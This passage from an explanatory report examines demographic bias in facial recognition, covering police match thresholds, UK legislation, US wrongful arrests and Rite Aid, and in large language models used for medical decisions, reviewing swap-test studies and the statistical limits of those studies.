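Its later inspection was more critical. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face comparison software, summarises the findings published in November 2026. In some cases officers had relied on a possible match without enough other checks. Forces did not always record their searches, so a person could become a suspect with no record of why. They had also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, so the people in them remained in the gallery.

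Police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, compared with 56% in 2024. The increase suggests that forces have not gone back to the stricter threshold, though the two figures may not cover comparable searches.

The government announced new legislation on 4 November 2026. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises a watchdog that could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology, a legal code of practice, and independent testing for bias by age, sex and race. The Home Office had expected the replacement algorithm to be in use in 2026, but it will now be available to forces from 2027.

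Mandatory testing alone would not have prevented the 2024 reversal, because police chiefs already had the test results when they lowered the threshold. The announcement does not set a maximum gap between groups or specify who will choose the threshold. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but asked who would judge whether each use was acceptable and whether the watchdog would have enough money. He expects the details in the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet introduced in Parliament when he made his statement on 17 November.

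### Wrongful arrests in the United States

The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in the United States by March 2026, mostly of Black people. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen. Both figures are minimums, since a case usually becomes public only if the person or a lawyer discovers that police used the software.

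One of the longest detentions was that of Lipps, a white grandmother from Tennessee. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were investigating bank fraud when a face recognition search wrongly pointed to her. Her complaint alleges that the police treated the match as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, without any corroborating evidence (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*).

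In July 2025 US marshals arrested a grandmother at gunpoint while she was babysitting four children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*. She spent nearly six months in jail over crimes committed in a state she had never visited. She could not pay her bills and lost her home. In September 2026 she sued for $10 million. The police deny wrongdoing, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026).

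In a similar case, police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a judge refused in November to dismiss his lawsuit, ruling that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". According to Osorio's complaint, the department's policy already treated a match only as a lead, so a written rule may not be enough if detectives can ignore it. The court has not yet decided whether the detective ignored the policy.

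### Software errors, poor images and skipped checks

The known facts of four cases suggest where each investigation could have stopped.

| Person | Accusation | What should have raised doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Christopher Gatlin | Assault | The photograph was grainy and showed a hooded, partly hidden face, and police had no corroborating evidence |
| Porcha Woodruff | Carjacking | She was eight months pregnant, and the suspect in the video was not |
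| Lipps | Bank fraud in North Dakota | She had never been to North Dakota |
| Alain Vizcay Osorio | Cheque fraud | He was not at the bank |

In all four cases, the software produced the wrong name, and without the software police would probably never have suspected a woman in Tennessee of fraud in North Dakota. But a wrong name is an expected result of such searches. If the culprit is not in the gallery and the police apply no threshold, even an algorithm that is equally accurate for every group will return an innocent person.

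Gatlin's case, which put him in jail for 17 months, was partly a problem of image quality. According to the Federation of American Scientists, nobody could have expected a reliable identification from that photograph. More diverse training data cannot reveal a face hidden by a hood, but a police force could refuse to search with such a picture. Poor images are common. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches* reports that a Scottish review found a "sizeable portion" of the images collected from 2019 to 2024 unusable for forensic face recognition.

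Police could have exposed the mistake by checking where Osorio had been or considering that Woodruff was pregnant, without knowing how the software worked. They did not make these checks, and better pictures would not have replaced them.

Having a person compare the faces again is a weaker check, although it is one of Britain's main safeguards. The software has searched thousands or millions of photographs for the one most like the suspect, so an innocent person at the top of the list will often closely resemble the suspect. The Federation notes that the software is often more accurate than people and tends to fail on difficult pictures, where a human reviewer may be unable to correct it. In some American cases, police also made suggestive remarks that prompted witnesses to confirm the match, so the witnesses' agreement added little independent evidence.

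Researchers cannot tell from the wrongful arrests alone how much the algorithms' racial gap in accuracy contributed to them. Most of the people arrested were Black, but that could also reflect whom police search for, whose photographs they hold and how carefully they check a Black suspect's alibi. To separate these causes, researchers would need records of all searches, including those that did not lead to an arrest.

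### Rite Aid's shops

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. Because of false matches, staff confronted customers, expelled some and searched an 11-year-old girl. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Rite Aid had installed the system mainly in areas with disproportionately non-white populations, used poor-quality photographs and trained its employees badly.

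Rite Aid's choice of shops would have caused unequal harm even with an unbiased algorithm. At an error rate of one in 1,000, a chain that scans 100,000 customers in one district and 10,000 in another will wrongly flag 100 people in the first and ten in the second. Federal regulators also found a higher rate of false positives in Rite Aid shops serving mainly Black and Asian communities, and they banned the company from using face recognition in its shops for five years. Retraining the software could have reduced the difference in error rates, but it would not have changed which shops had the cameras.

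### What a better algorithm could still change

The British test supports the view that how facial recognition is used determines the harm it does. With the same software and training data, the false positive rate for Black women ranged from 72% to zero depending on the threshold, a far larger change than any published retraining experiment has produced. Requiring independent evidence could also protect people whom no threshold would, such as an innocent man with a very close lookalike.

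These remedies do not satisfy those who want police to stop using the technology. A stricter threshold makes the remaining matches more reliable, which makes surveillance more useful to police.

There is still a narrower case for better training data. The threshold sets the balance between false positives and missed matches, but the algorithm determines how many missed matches come with a given rate of false positives. Police chiefs abandoned the stricter threshold because it produced fewer leads. If the algorithm had told Black women apart as well as it did white women, forces could have kept the lower threshold without the same gap in false positives, and would have had less reason to resist a fix.

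Separate thresholds for different groups would be a partial substitute. In the test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 for Black women alone would have cut their false positive rate from 9.9% to 1.2% and their correct match rate from 99.4% to 98.0%. But an officer or a program would first have to guess an unknown person's race and sex from a picture, and the guess would be least reliable for the poor-quality images that cause the most trouble.

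## Do very large models remove the gap?

Developers trained most of the medical and face recognition models discussed so far on data gathered for a single task. Large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, are trained on text from much of the web, and many now accept images too. If a shortage of examples causes the gap between groups, this much data might close it.

Very large models might remove the gap because even a small share of a huge dataset contains many examples. A group that appears in 1% of a billion photographs appears in ten million of them, far more than any collection of medical images contains. In Rolf and colleagues' formula for a group's error, both terms that depend on the number of examples shrink as the dataset grows, even if the group's share stays the same. Broad early training may also make balance in the fine-tuning data less important. Alloula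 and colleagues found that a group's share of that data matters little when a model already represents the groups similarly.

But more data does not reduce the formula's last term, δ, because the added web and medical text also contains stereotypes and records of unequal treatment. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (Siddiqui, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reports stereotyped links between medical jobs and demographic groups in CLIP and OpenCLIP, which were trained on web-scale data.

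A group can also appear too often. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, a 2026 study, OpenAI's o3-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote 36,000 imaginary patient cases covering 18 conditions. Compared with US disease statistics, both models over-represented Black patients, by a median of 44% for o3-mini and 31% for DeepSeek-R1.

### Unequal accuracy and unequal treatment

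A large model can be less accurate on real scans or records from one group. Earlier X-ray models, for example, missed more disease in women and Black patients. A large model can also treat two otherwise identical cases differently because one patient is described as "Black" and the other as "white". Researchers test for this by changing only the patient's stated identity.

Most tests of recent models use this kind of swap, but a model can pass and still read photographs of dark skin badly, because the test does not change the photograph. A model that ignored sex would also pass, even though it would interpret the same troponin level identically in men and women, whose normal ranges differ.

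### Swap tests in 2026

American doctors give less pain treatment to patients from racial and ethnic minorities than to white patients. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) looked for the same pattern in 17 language models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and versions of Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen. They gave the models written cases of patients in pain and varied only the patient's race and sex, which were either stated or implied by a name.

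In the larger of Young and Matthews's two studies, none of 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Without correction, about 69 would be significant by chance. On a set of 50 cases written by clinicians, 237 of 238 differences in the pain rating were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The results for opioids are less certain. In the smaller study, Young and Matthews could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

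Young and Matthews also measured how often a model changes its answer when nothing in the case has changed. In earlier research they cite, the rate was 2.5% to 23.7% for six clinical models. Their previous audit of emergency triage found that swapping a patient's gender changed 9.9% to 43.8% of answers, but some of those answers would probably have changed even if the gender had stayed the same.

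Chance may also explain the results of Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*. They tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 published radiology cases, each in eight versions with different combinations of patient race and sex. They concluded that the models were biased because diagnostic accuracy differed significantly in 10 comparisons by race and 4 by sex. But they made 216 comparisons by race and 72 by sex without correcting for multiple comparisons, so chance alone would produce about 11 significant differences by race and 4 by sex.

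The largest difference between two racial groups of the same sex was 3.5 percentage points, for Gemini. The cases had appeared in a journal between 1998 and 2024, so the models' training data may have included some of the answers. A model that reproduces an answer from its training data is unlikely to change it when the patient's race changes.

In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026) found systematic but tiny differences. They gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 705 dental X-rays and varied the patient's race and sex in the accompanying text. GPT-5.4 recommended more invasive treatment for patients labelled Hispanic, by an average of 0.05 points on a five-point scale, which is equivalent to moving one patient in 20 up a step. Gemini recommended more invasive treatment for patients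 labelled Black, by about half as much. Claude's recommendations changed with race and sex on more of the measures than the other models' did. The researchers did not check whether any recommendation was correct.

In both the pain and the dental tests, the choice of model affected the results far more than the patient's identity did. In the pain study, models gave the white male patient the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model. The three dental models agreed on the diagnosis only slightly more often than by chance.

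Photographs of people raise a different problem, because the model may base its answer on someone's appearance. *FairLens* (2026) tested eight models that handle both images and text, using questions such as whether the person in a picture looked seriously ill. On the hiring questions, a second language model classified about a fifth of LLaMA-3.2-Vision's answers as biased, with similar rates across groups: 20.7% for answers about women, 22.1% for men, 21.7% for white people and 22.6% for Black people.

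Some models rely on a patient's demographics even when they have no other information. *Hearsay* (2026) examined what happens when a medical image fails to reach a model. The models still produced diagnoses, which varied with the patient's stated demographics.

By December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released newer models than the ones in these tests. Hospitals may keep using open models such as Llama for longer, because they can run them on their own computers.

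### Labels that changed the advice

Other swap tests have found large effects, often for labels other than race and sex. The best known is *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, April 2025). According to the review *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the researchers ran 1,000 emergency cases through nine models, varying the patient's identity in 32 ways, and collected more than 1.7 million answers.

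The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times more often for some LGBTQIA+ groups than for other patients. They also offered more advanced scans to patients labelled as high-income. Neither the clinical details nor medical guidelines justified the differences.

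Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, repeated the test on the newer GPT-5 with 500 cases and found no improvement over GPT-4o. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in every case, compared with 41% to 73% for similar groups with GPT-4o. Random variation cannot explain a rate of 100%. The label alone was enough to prompt the recommendation, whatever had brought the patient to hospital.

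GPT-5's diagnoses from written radiology cases did not differ significantly by race, so a demographic label may affect a model's recommendations more than its diagnoses. Saravi and colleagues cite a study in which four leading models proposed worse psychiatric treatment when the prompt included the patient's race, although their diagnoses were largely unaffected.

A 2026 study by Philip Jarrett and colleagues compared language models' choices with what later happened to real patients. Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports that the researchers took emergency records from two American hospitals and paired patients who looked equally ill on arrival. Only one patient in each pair later deteriorated. The researchers had several models choose whom to treat first, then added one detail to the record of the patient who would get worse.

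Describing that patient as a frequent visitor turned the choice against them in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5%. Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift across the 221,556 comparisons. An audit limited to race and sex would have missed the most harmful labels, much as comparing the standard groups hid larger gaps in Bissoto and colleagues' X-ray study.

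### Summaries of care records

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested language models on summarising care needs, a task that some British and American care services already give them. He took descriptions of 617 older people's needs from a London council's records and made a male and a female version of each. Four models summarised both versions. Two were small open models from 2024, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, and two were from 2019. The table counts the words in the summaries that relate to three subjects.

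| Subject | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |

Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women on any measure. Gemma used 5% more words about physical health for men and 8% more about mental health. It also described men's needs more bluntly. In one pair, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" while the woman had "subsequent health complications". Gemma called a medical history or need "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women.

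The models almost never invented a diagnosis, so the gap in Gemma's summaries came mostly from leaving out or softening women's problems. Councils allocate care according to need, and a manager who reads only the summary could underestimate a woman's needs. Rickman did not test whether the summaries changed anyone's decision.

Gemma's output differed more by gender than that of either 2019 model, so newer models are not automatically fairer. But Llama 3's result shows that a model trained on huge amounts of text need not have this fault, though it may still have others. Rickman cites another study that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia articles.

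### X-rays of real patients

Swap tests cannot show whether a large model is equally accurate for real men and women. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested this with CheXzero, a research model. Its developers started from CLIP and trained it, without disease labels, to match chest X-rays from a Boston hospital with the radiologists' reports. Training without disease labels could in theory avoid some labelling mistakes, but not mistakes in the reports.

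On 666 X-rays from Stanford, CheXzero detected three conditions about as well as, or better than, three radiologists, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94. But the rate of missed disease differed more between groups for the model than for the radiologists. In the Boston data, it wrongly cleared women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40 more often. As in Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues' study, a shortage of women in the data probably doesn't explain the gap between the sexes.

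Yang and colleagues also compared CheXzero with a conventional model trained on disease labels. On data from Boston, the two were almost equally accurate overall, and CheXzero had smaller gaps between groups. On data from four other sources, in the United States, Spain and Vietnam, the conventional model generally had the smaller gaps. Broader training therefore did not reliably make the results more equal.

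Some of the gaps may come from the threshold. Groups with more missed disease tended to have fewer false alarms, and disease rates differed between groups, so Bernhardt and colleagues' objection to earlier X-ray studies applies here too. The published p-values, as low as 10⁻²⁰⁶, are also too small, probably because the test treated 1,000 resamples of the same 666 images as independent data.

CheXzero's internal representations predicted a patient's sex with an AUC of 0.92 and whether the patient was Black with an AUC of 0.78. Radiologists identified a patient's race from an X-ray barely better than chance. The model may therefore use race as a shortcut, but these results do not prove that it does.

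### Can more data make results worse?

Developers trust larger datasets partly because of scaling laws, which describe how a model's score improves as its training data grows. Diaz and Madaio (2023), in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, argue that a single score can hide a decline for some groups. A small gain for a large group can outweigh a large drop for a small one, just as it can in training.

Their main example of such a decline comes from translation and other multilingual work. A model has a limited number of parameters, which its languages must share. Adding languages can therefore lower performance on all of them, and the drop tends to be largest for languages with little data. This happens when the model is too small for its data, so a larger model can reduce the effect.

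Their second argument would apply to a model of any size. As a model reaches more communities, its users have more ideas of what a good answer is, and some of these conflict. If two communities disagree about whether a joke is offensive, no dataset can make one answer right for both. *Harm is not Universal* (2026) reports a similar result for models trained to detect content that particular communities consider harmful. More examples improved detection for one community and made little difference for another.

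Diaz and Madaio ran no experiments of their own, and the result for harmful content shows no improvement rather than a decline. Their argument about values is also weaker for much of medicine. A biopsy can settle whether a lesion is cancer, even though communities may disagree about what makes a good conversation with a doctor.

### Why the cause is hard to find

Researchers tested how the share of women in X-ray data affects a model by retraining the same model on different mixes of women and men. They can't do this with GPT, Claude or Gemini, because the companies keep the models' parameters and most of the training data secret. A swap test can show that changing a label changed the answer, but not where the model learned to respond to that label.

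Developers also train language models further after the first stage, for example on people's ratings of their answers. This can teach a model to be careful when a prompt mentions race, even if it learned a stereotype earlier. GPT-2 and GPT-3, which did not have this later training, recommended different pain treatment depending on the patient's race and gender. Young and Matthews found no such difference in newer models, even when only a name hinted at identity. The later training may be the reason, but the newer models also differ in size and data.

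Differences in prompts and model versions also make studies harder to compare. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a 2025 study of Chinese models, found that Qwen's answers suggested women needed less pain medication, but Young and Matthews found no such difference in the versions they tested.

Open models allow a more informative experiment, because developers often release one version from before the later training and one from after it. Running the same swapped cases through both would show whether a bias was present after the first stage, and whether the later training removed it, hid it or added it.
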